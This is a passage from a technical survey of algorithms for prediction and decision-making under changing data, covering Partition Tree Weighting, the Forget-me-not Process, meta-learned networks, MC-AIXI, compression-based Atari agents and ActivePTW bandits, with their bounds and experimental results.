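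The table omits three of the eight possible partitions of four steps, including the one that separates the first bit from the other three. The method can still represent such a change by adding extra cuts. To start a segment at a given time, it repeatedly halves the stretch containing that time until a boundary falls there, and each halving adds one segment. Veness and colleagues prove that every partition has an allowed refinement, which keeps all its cuts and may add others, with at most $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 1$ times as many segments.

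The extra cuts lengthen the code because they lower the partition's prior weight and make the base model start again in every segment. If a sequence of 1,024 bits has a single change after bit 512, two segments are enough, and the redundancy with KT estimators is at most 14 bits. A change after bit 341 needs 11 segments, and the same calculation gives a bound of about 53 bits. The actual redundancy is often lower, since a partition with fewer cuts can place a boundary close enough to the true change point.

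For KT base models and a source with $m$ segments, the redundancy is of order

$$m\,(\log_2 n)^2.$$

This guarantee is of the same order as those of the earlier low-computation methods. Willems's exact average needs only about $\log_2 n$ bits per change, plus the bits to learn each segment's probability, so reducing the computation weakens the guarantee by a factor of about $\log_2 n$.

The method can also switch among a fixed list of models by using a Bayesian mixture of them as its base model. Its bound is then weaker than that of the switching rule in Context Tree Switching. For two equally weighted models and one switch in a 1,024-bit sequence, the bound is 66 bits instead of 22. Veness and colleagues argue that their prior better prevents change points from bunching together, which may help on some data, but they did not test this use.

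### Tests on synthetic and real data

Veness and colleagues tested Partition Tree Weighting on artificial bit sequences with random change points and a random probability of a 1 in each segment, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Partition Tree Weighting had clearly the lowest redundancy when there were few segments. With many segments, the method of György, Linder and Lugosi was slightly better at the setting used in the test, though that setting made it five times slower. These redundancy results fit Partition Tree Weighting's prior, which favours long segments.

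They also replaced the KT estimators inside Context Tree Switching, at a depth of 48 bits, and compressed the Calgary Corpus. The table gives bits per byte for some of the files and the unweighted mean for all 18.

| Base model | book1 | geo | obj1 | obj2 | pic | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KT estimator | 2.17 | 4.38 | 3.73 | 2.39 | 0.79 | 2.29 |
| KT with fading counts | 2.18 | 4.30 | 3.67 | 2.31 | 0.78 | 2.27 |
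| Partition Tree Weighting | 2.17 | 4.20 | 3.64 | 2.25 | 0.77 | 2.26 |
| György, Linder and Lugosi | 2.41 | 4.27 | 4.13 | 2.72 | 0.78 | 2.76 |
| Live-and-die coding | 2.60 | 4.37 | 4.52 | 3.07 | 0.80 | 3.11 |

Almost all the gains were on binary files, and results on text hardly changed. Fading counts, which are simpler and faster, gave more than half of the average improvement and did better by 0.01 on paper5 and progc.

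The poor scores of the other two methods are more striking. They probably do poorly because most nodes in a context tree see only a few bits, so every bit added to the code length to allow for changes matters. At a fixed depth, Partition Tree Weighting puts half its prior weight on a single segment, so it adds at most 1 bit when nothing changes. No theorem covers the combined compressor, and Veness and colleagues left a redundancy bound for it to future work.

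### Remembering sources that return

Partition Tree Weighting starts every segment with an untrained base model, even if the same source appeared earlier. Relearning is quick for a KT estimator, which learns a coin's bias from a few bits, but a large neural network may need thousands of examples. *The Forget-me-not Process* (Milan, Veness and colleagues, 2016) keeps the partition tree and adds a pool of trained models that can be reused in new segments.

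At the start of each segment, the algorithm gives half the weight to an untrained base model and divides the other half equally among the stored models. With 16 stored models, the segment's code length is at most 5 bits longer than if the algorithm had used the best stored model alone. When the segment ends, the algorithm finds which of the models available at its start gave the data the highest probability. It trains a copy of that model on the segment and adds the copy to the pool. A model of a recurring source can therefore learn from many separate segments.

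This choice of what to store is greedy. For a known partition, a more thorough method would keep two versions of every model after each segment, one trained on the new data and one not, so the pool would double each time and reach 512 models by the tenth segment. The greedy rule stores one model per closed segment. It assumes that an untrained model scores best on a new source and that a model with more experience of a source always beats one with less. One of the NIPS 2016 reviews of *The Forget-me-not Process* pointed out that neither assumption is guaranteed to hold, because any stretch of data can be atypical.

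Even so, the partition tree closes almost $2n$ segments over $n$ steps, so the pool keeps growing and the total time is of order $n^2 \log n$. Capping the pool at $k$ models reduces this to $nk\log n$. In the capped version, the newly trained copy replaces the old model if the copy also predicts the old model's data better. The algorithm adds nothing if the pool as a whole already predicts the new segment well enough. Otherwise it adds the copy and, if the pool is full, drops the oldest model. It also ignores very short segments.

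The bound proved for the Forget-me-not Process has the same order as the one for Partition Tree Weighting and is no tighter for sources that repeat. It follows from the half weight on an untrained model, which limits how much the pool of stored models can increase the loss. Milan and colleagues state this increase as one bit per true segment. But every segment of the refined partition can add one bit, so their argument supports only a limit of $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil + 1$ bits per true segment, which leaves the order of the bound unchanged. Several reviewers complained that the theory showed no benefit in the case the method was designed for, so the evidence for remembering comes from experiments.

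In the coin test, an opponent picks one of seven biased coins at random, flips it about 200 times on average, and picks again. The predictor sees only the flips. The paper measures redundancy in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). Converted to bits, the averages over 10,000 runs of 5,000 flips were:

| Predictor | Redundancy |
|---|---|
| KT estimator | 1,131 bits |
| Partition Tree Weighting | 227 bits |
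| Forget-me-not, at most 15 models | 214 bits |
| Forget-me-not, unlimited pool | 213 bits |

Nearly all of the improvement came from detecting changes, and memory reduced the remaining redundancy by only 6%. Capping the pool made almost no difference. A KT estimator needs at most 4.8 bits to learn a coin's bias over 200 flips, and picking one model from a pool of that size can take about as many bits, so reusing a stored model could save little.

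Handwritten digits gave the opposite result. The stream consisted of about 2 million small black-and-white images, in runs of around 300 images of the same digit. The base model was MADE, a neural network that assigns probabilities to whole images. MADE alone needed 135.7 bits per image, and Partition Tree Weighting needed the same, because restarting a model that learns slowly doesn't help. The Forget-me-not Process needed 124.2 bits, and separate networks trained in advance and given the digit to expect needed 119.5, so memory closed about 70% of the gap between MADE alone and the pretrained networks.

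The last test was a stream of unlabelled Atari frames from 45 games, in runs of about 400 frames. Milan and colleagues report that the method quickly built a separate model for each game and assigned new frames to the right one, but their evidence is a video, and they give no accuracy figure. All three test streams were built from sources that recur, so the results show that the method can exploit repetition but not how often ordinary data contain enough of it. One reviewer lowered their rating because the paper had no concrete application, and another asked why an agent playing Atari would not be told which game it was in.

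### Networks trained on changing data

Genewein, Delétang, Veness and colleagues showed in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) that neural networks can learn much of this behaviour from examples. They trained recurrent networks and Transformers to predict piecewise stationary bit sequences. When the training data follow the prior of Partition Tree Weighting, that algorithm is the best possible predictor on average, so an ideal network would make the same predictions.

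Half the sequences drawn from that prior contain no change, and one in eight contains exactly one. A 256-bit sequence still has four changes on average, because the probability of $k$ changes falls only slowly, roughly as $k^{-3/2}$. Genewein and colleagues show that this slow decline requires a split probability of exactly one half. Any other value makes large numbers of changes exponentially unlikely.

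They tested each network on 10,000 new sequences of 256 bits and repeated the training from ten random starting points. On data from the Partition Tree Weighting prior, the best run of every type of network came close to the exact algorithm, though the plain recurrent network did slightly worse than the others. On data from one of Willems's priors, every network in every run matched his exact average almost perfectly. When changes came at regular intervals, the networks learned when to expect them and did as well as a KT estimator restarted at each change. The networks also beat Willems's method on segments with uniformly random lengths, for which no efficient exact predictor was known.

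The networks also learned patterns specific to the length of their training sequences. Those trained on 256-bit sequences predicted as if a change were likely at bit 128. On a 512-bit sequence, where the prior makes a change most likely at bit 256, they underestimated the chance of a change there. On sequences of up to 4,096 bits, all of the networks fell further behind the exact algorithm. LSTMs performed best, while the Transformer did poorly as soon as sequences exceeded its training length.

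*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proves that a Transformer can in principle do this kind of calculation. For a linear rule that changes once at an unknown time, the paper constructs a Transformer that approximates the exact Bayesian average over the possible change points to any chosen accuracy. The number of attention heads (the parts that look up earlier positions) grows with the number of candidate times, but the number of layers does not. In experiments with sequences of 30 examples, where the rule changed somewhere between the 10th and the 20th, the trained networks' errors closely followed those of the exact average.

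Networks trained only on sources with fixed statistics do not learn to detect changes. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained Transformers on sequences of paired symbols, with each half of the pair following its own fixed statistics. They then changed the statistics of both halves after 256 symbols, without warning. The network adapted as slowly as an exact Bayesian predictor that assumes a fixed source. After 1,024 symbols, it still needed 0.35 bits per symbol more than it would have without the change.

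## From predictors to agents

So far, the predictor has had no effect on the data. An agent also chooses actions, which affect the data it receives. The redundancy bounds still apply because they hold for every sequence, but they cover only the data the agent collected. An agent can therefore predict everything it sees almost perfectly and still have no information about an action it has never tried.

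### Planning with context trees

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is an ideal agent that predicts its observations and rewards with Solomonoff's mixture over all computable sources, extended to take the agent's actions as inputs. It picks the action with the highest expected total reward up to a fixed horizon, assuming that it will also choose the best action at every later step. Let $h$ be the history so far, $x$ the next percept (an observation together with a reward $r$) and $\xi$ the mixture's prediction. The highest expected total reward with $k$ steps left is then

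$$V_k(h)=\max_a\sum_x \xi(x\mid h,a)\,\big[r+V_{k-1}(hax)\big],\qquad V_0=0.$$

AIXI takes the action that reaches this maximum. It plans by working through the formula for every possible future up to the horizon. Nobody can compute the prediction, and exact planning takes far too long. In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness and colleagues instead used Context Tree Weighting for prediction and random sampling for planning, producing the first version of AIXI that could run on an ordinary workstation.

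Context Tree Weighting normally learns from every bit. The agent's version adds each action's bits to the history, so that later predictions can use them as context, but does not update the KT counts for those bits. The trees therefore predict percepts given actions, not the actions themselves.

The agent also needs a separate tree for each bit of the percept. In the paper's Pacman test, 16 bits describe the surroundings and 8 encode the reward. A single tree's context contains only the most recent bits, which may not show whether the next bit belongs to a wall sensor or to the reward. Using one tree per position removes this ambiguity. The tree for bit $i$ uses $D+i-1$ bits of context, made up of the $i-1$ earlier bits of the same percept and the $D$ bits of history before that percept. The probability of a percept is the product of the trees' predictions, and this product is still an exact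 mixture over all combinations of trees.

Exact planning in Pacman, with 4 actions and 24-bit percepts, would have to consider $2^{104}$ possible futures just to look four steps ahead. The agent samples futures instead and stores them in a search tree. At a point in the search with history $h$, it picks the action $a$ that maximises

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}},$$

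where $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward in earlier simulations that took the action, $T$ counts visits, $m$ is the number of steps left before the horizon, and each reward lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This is the UCB (upper confidence bound) rule. Its second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.

The agent then draws a random percept from the context trees and updates them as if the percept were real. Once the simulation goes beyond the stored search tree, the agent picks random actions until the simulation reaches the horizon. It then includes the total reward in the averages along the path and undoes the updates to the context trees. Because the model learns during each simulation, the search can in principle find that an action is worth taking for the information it would provide.

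Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small problems, including mazes with uninformative observations and games against simple opponents. After a learning phase with random exploration, they measured the average reward over 5,000 steps without exploration. The agent matched or beat two earlier learning agents, U-Tree and Active-LZ, wherever they could run all of them. It also came close to the best possible score, with the following resources for some of the problems:

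| Problem | Steps of experience | Time per decision | Average reward | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | 5 million | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The simpler planner tries each first action and then acts at random. It did about as well on most of the problems, so the learned model mattered more than the search. The clear exception is Extended Tiger, where the agent has to listen for a tiger while seated, then stand up, then open the door without the tiger. The simpler planner scored about the same there as an agent that only listens, which receives a penalty of 1 per step.

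The rock-paper-scissors opponent always repeats rock after winning with it, and otherwise plays at random. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, then play paper. This strategy averages a quarter of a point per round, which matches the agent's score.

The Pacman test was much larger, with about $10^{60}$ states, and the agent could see only nearby walls, food and ghosts. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. Its score rose with experience and search time. Nobody knows the best possible score, and the paper doesn't compare the agent with any others on this game.

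The theory is stronger for prediction than for action. If the trees can represent the environment, the total squared error of the value estimates for any fixed policy grows only logarithmically with time. Veness and colleagues argue that the agent's average reward should approach the optimum if no mistake is permanent, but they acknowledge that this argument is not fully rigorous.

They admit two main limitations. First, the agent does poorly if no tree of bounded depth predicts the environment well, and it needs too much experience if only a very large tree predicts it well, so they considered real images and audio out of reach. Second, planning to gain information takes too much computation unless the horizon is very short. In practice, the agent looked 2 to 12 steps ahead and relied on random actions to explore.

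### Learned models of Atari screens

Simulated futures become less reliable with every step, because each prediction builds on the errors of the previous ones. In *Compress and Control* (2014), Veness, Bellemare and colleagues estimated the value of an action without simulation.

Their agent keeps a separate compressor for each combination of an action and a return, which is the total reward over the next $m$ steps. Once those steps have passed, the agent trains the matching compressor on the screen where it took the action. To evaluate action $a$ on a new screen $s$, it measures how well each of the action's compressors would encode that screen, and applies Bayes' rule:

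$$P(z\mid s,a)=\frac{\rho(s\mid z,a)\,\rho(z\mid a)}{\sum_{z'}\rho(s\mid z',a)\,\rho(z'\mid a)}, \qquad Q(s,a)=\sum_z z\,P(z\mid s,a).$$

Suppose returns of +1 and −1 have been equally common, and the compressor for +1 encodes the new screen in 3 fewer bits than the compressor for −1. Then +1 has a probability of 8/9, and the estimated value is 7/9.

Even with a Lempel-Ziv compressor, which encodes repeated strings as references to earlier ones, the agent learned to play Pong about as well as the built-in opponent. With Skip Context Tree Switching as the compressor, it played almost optimally. Veness and colleagues used the same screen model to simulate futures for a tree search. That agent never scored above −14 in Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and did no better than random play in Q*bert and Freeway. So a model can be good enough for recognising promising screens but too inaccurate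 for planning.

The method needs more compressors as the number of possible returns grows, and the proof that its estimates converge assumes a fixed policy, which a learning agent does not have.

Context trees later took on a narrower task. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, used a Context Tree Switching model to judge how new a screen was. Veness gave feedback on the paper but was not an author. Counting visits to each screen is useless when almost every screen is new, so they derived a pseudo-count from the model. Let $\rho$ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and $\rho'$ the probability immediately afterwards. If these behaved like ordinary frequencies, $\hat N/\hat n$ and $(\hat N+1)/(\hat n+1)$, the count would be

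$$\hat N = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}.$$

For a screen with a low probability, the pseudo-count is about 1 if one more viewing doubles that probability and about 100 if one more viewing raises it by 1%. The agent received a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat N + 0.01}$, which is about 0.05 in the first case and 0.005 in the second.

In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very sparse rewards, the agent reached 15 of the first level's 24 rooms within 50 million frames, compared with 2 for the same agent without the bonus. Bellemare and colleagues also had to mix complete observed returns into the learning target, because performance quickly deteriorated without them.

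Neural networks have replaced context trees in both roles. The 2016 agent already used a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the value of each action from the screen. In 2017, Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues replaced the Context Tree Switching model with PixelCNN, a neural network that predicts images pixel by pixel (*Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models*). The new agent reached a higher maximum score in 52 of 57 games.

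Pseudo-counts rely on a model raising the probability of whatever it has just seen, and on each new screen changing the model less over time. Neither is certain for a neural network, so Ostrovski and colleagues treated any fall in probability as zero change and scaled the increases down as training continued. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes another 2017 method, which derived pseudo-counts from a density model over features.

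### When an agent's own actions mislead it

A model trained on recordings of an expert predicts actions, which the trees in the Monte-Carlo agent never do. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which Veness and Hutter co-authored, explains why turning such a model into an agent by sampling its predicted action at each step can fail.

In an example from Ortega and colleagues, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model has learned from an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box. The model now has to choose without that knowledge, so it picks each box with probability ½. If it then treats its choice as ordinary data, it infers that the prize must be in the box it picked, because the expert would only have opened the box with the prize. It predicts a prize with certainty, when the true probability is ½. Ortega and colleagues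 call this error self-delusion.

The remedy is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which change what happens next but are no evidence about facts that were already settled. Let $\theta$ be the hidden location, $a$ the action and $o$ the result. Ordinary updating multiplies the prior $P(\theta)$ by the expert's probability of taking that action, $P(a\mid\theta)$, and by the probability of the result, $P(o\mid\theta,a)$. For an intervention, written $do(a)$, the agent leaves out the expert's probability:

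$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The agent therefore learns only from the results of its actions. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, it correctly concludes that the prize is in box 2, whereas ordinary updating would have given this outcome a probability of zero.

The error arises only when a hidden fact influenced the expert's actions. If the agent can see where the prize is, both ways of updating give the same predictions. Ortega and colleagues add that rich observations often identify the task well enough to limit the problem. Standard reinforcement learning avoids the error by leaving the agent's actions out of the probability model, as the Monte-Carlo agent did.

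### The Bayesian Control Rule

In *Partition Tree Weighting for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits*, Veness and colleagues set out to encode percepts and actions together, so that the code for the actions could also serve as a way of acting. This makes self-delusion a real danger. They used the Bayesian Control Rule, which Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun had developed. Each possible environment $\rho$ has a desired policy $\pi_\rho$, and the agent chooses its next action from the mixture

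$$\hat\pi(a_t\mid h_{<t})=\sum_\rho w^\rho_{t-1}\,\pi_\rho(a_t\mid h_{<t}),$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history so far. The posterior weights $w^\rho$ depend only on how well each environment predicted the percepts given the actions. Among all ways of choosing the next action, this one has the shortest expected code length under the posterior.

An agent can follow the rule by drawing one environment from the posterior and using the policy for that environment. If each policy maximises expected reward in its own environment, the result is Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. An agent that assigns a 70% probability to arm 1 being the best will pull that arm 70% of the time.

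The redundancy relative to the true environment $\mu$ and its desired policy is at most

$$-\log_2 w^\mu_0-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log_2 w^\mu_{i-1}.$$

The first term is the usual bound for a mixture. The second is new and arises because an agent has to choose actions. An agent may need to know which model is right, whereas a predictor can do well without identifying the true source, because a wrong model that makes the same predictions is just as useful. If the weight of the true environment stays at ½, the bound grows by 1 bit at every step.

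### ActivePTW

Veness and colleagues applied the rule to a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several arms. Each arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, and the probabilities change at unknown times. Lost reward is the difference in the probability of reward between the best arm and the chosen one, summed over the run.

Their algorithm, ActivePTW, uses Partition Tree Weighting to average over possible change points, and keeps a separate KT estimator for each arm in every open segment. At each step, it does three things:

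1. It samples one of the open segments according to their posterior weights. This amounts to a guess about how far back the data are still relevant.
2. For each arm, it samples a success probability from the posterior for that segment. After $a$ failures and $b$ successes, this is a Beta distribution with parameters $b+\tfrac12$ and $a+\tfrac12$.
3. It pulls the arm with the highest sampled value and updates that arm's estimators with the result.

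With five arms, a run of up to $2^{20}$ steps needs only 105 estimators at a time, 21 per arm. Without its first step, the algorithm would be ordinary Thompson sampling.

The agent has to learn about all the arms again in each new segment, so the algorithm gives leaving a stretch of time undivided a prior weight of $A/(A+1)$, where $A$ is the number of arms, instead of the usual ½. With 50 arms, dividing a stretch adds 5.7 bits to the code length instead of 1. Veness and colleagues report that this prior worked much better than equal weights, and they used it in all their experiments.

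The prediction bound for Partition Tree Weighting still holds whichever arms the agent pulls. For $m$ segments and $n$ steps, the redundancy in predicting the rewards is of order $mA(\log_2 n)^2$. But the bound holds even for an agent that always pulls the same arm, so it does not guarantee any level of reward.

### Lost reward in the tests

In the main experiments, a change could occur at each step with a fixed probability, and every change gave all the arms new success probabilities, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The comparison included MASTER, which schedules restarts of a standard bandit algorithm and tests for changes, and UCB, which assumes that nothing changes. These are some of the average lost rewards:

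| Arms | Change rate | ActivePTW | MASTER | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0001 | 454 | 4,512 | 8,140 | 9,767 |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 1,038 | 6,630 | 10,145 | 14,351 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 16,559 | 14,856 | 15,212 | 36,998 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 2,850 | 12,507 | 5,517 | 10,798 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 10,837 | 14,194 | 7,723 | 26,953 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 28,429 | 19,597 | 15,557 | 42,614 |

The paper gives the length of these runs as a million steps, but the scores for random play fit runs of 100,000 steps. With five arms, the best arm has an average success probability of 5/6 and a randomly chosen arm has 1/2. Over a million steps, random play should therefore have about 333,000 fewer successes than always playing the best arm, but the reported figure is about 33,300. The ranking of the algorithms still holds if they all ran for the same number of steps.

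ActivePTW had the lowest lost reward in 13 of the 16 settings. It also beat a version of UCB that uses only recent data, even though that version was given the average segment length in advance. On problems without changes, ActivePTW did almost exactly as well as Thompson sampling. The comparison with MASTER is less informative than it looks, because MASTER's tests for changes never triggered a restart.

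All three defeats came on problems with many arms and frequent changes. A likely reason is that ActivePTW explores each new segment from scratch. At a change rate of 0.01, a segment lasts about 100 steps, which allows only two pulls for each of 50 arms. The prior for an untested arm puts a lot of weight near 1, so even an arm that had just given ten rewards in a row would have the highest sampled value only about 10% of the time against 49 untested arms. UCB never restarts its exploration, so it can stay with a good arm when it finds one.

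### Changes the agent cannot see

Changes are fairly easy to detect when every arm gets a new reward probability, because the arm that the agent is pulling usually changes too. Veness and colleagues also built a case where that arm stays the same, using ten arms and two segments of 5,000 steps. Arm 1 gives a reward 20% of the time throughout. The other arms start at 10%, and arm 2 rises to 80% in the second segment. An agent that has settled on arm 1 sees no sign of the change and loses 0.6 per step on average, or up to 3,000 by the end. ActivePTW did about as badly as Thompson sampling, and MASTER beat both.

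A second version of ActivePTW forces some exploration. After sampling a segment of length $l$, it pulls a random arm with probability about $1/\sqrt l$, which is about 3% for a segment of 1,024 steps. This version handled the hidden change much better but lost more reward in the main tests. With five arms and a change rate of 0.0001, it lost 1,580, compared with 1,038 for the first version.

Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári proved that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. If an algorithm's lost reward grows only logarithmically on problems without changes, its lost reward must grow at least in proportion to $t/\log t$ on some problems with changes.

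There is no proof yet that either version of ActivePTW keeps lost reward low. For the version with forced exploration, Veness and colleagues prove that an arm's estimate quickly approaches its true value once the agent has pulled it often enough. They also try to show that every arm gets enough forced pulls. Their bound gives each arm at least $\sqrt n/A-\epsilon n$ pulls in a segment of $n$ steps, with a probability of at least $1-2A\,e^{-2\epsilon^2 n}$. But this probability is negative whenever the number of pulls is positive, so the bound doesn't guarantee that an arm gets any forced pulls.

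A standard multiplicative Chernoff bound would fix that step for long segments. Proving that the posterior over segments follows the changes quickly enough is harder, and Veness and colleagues left that to future work.
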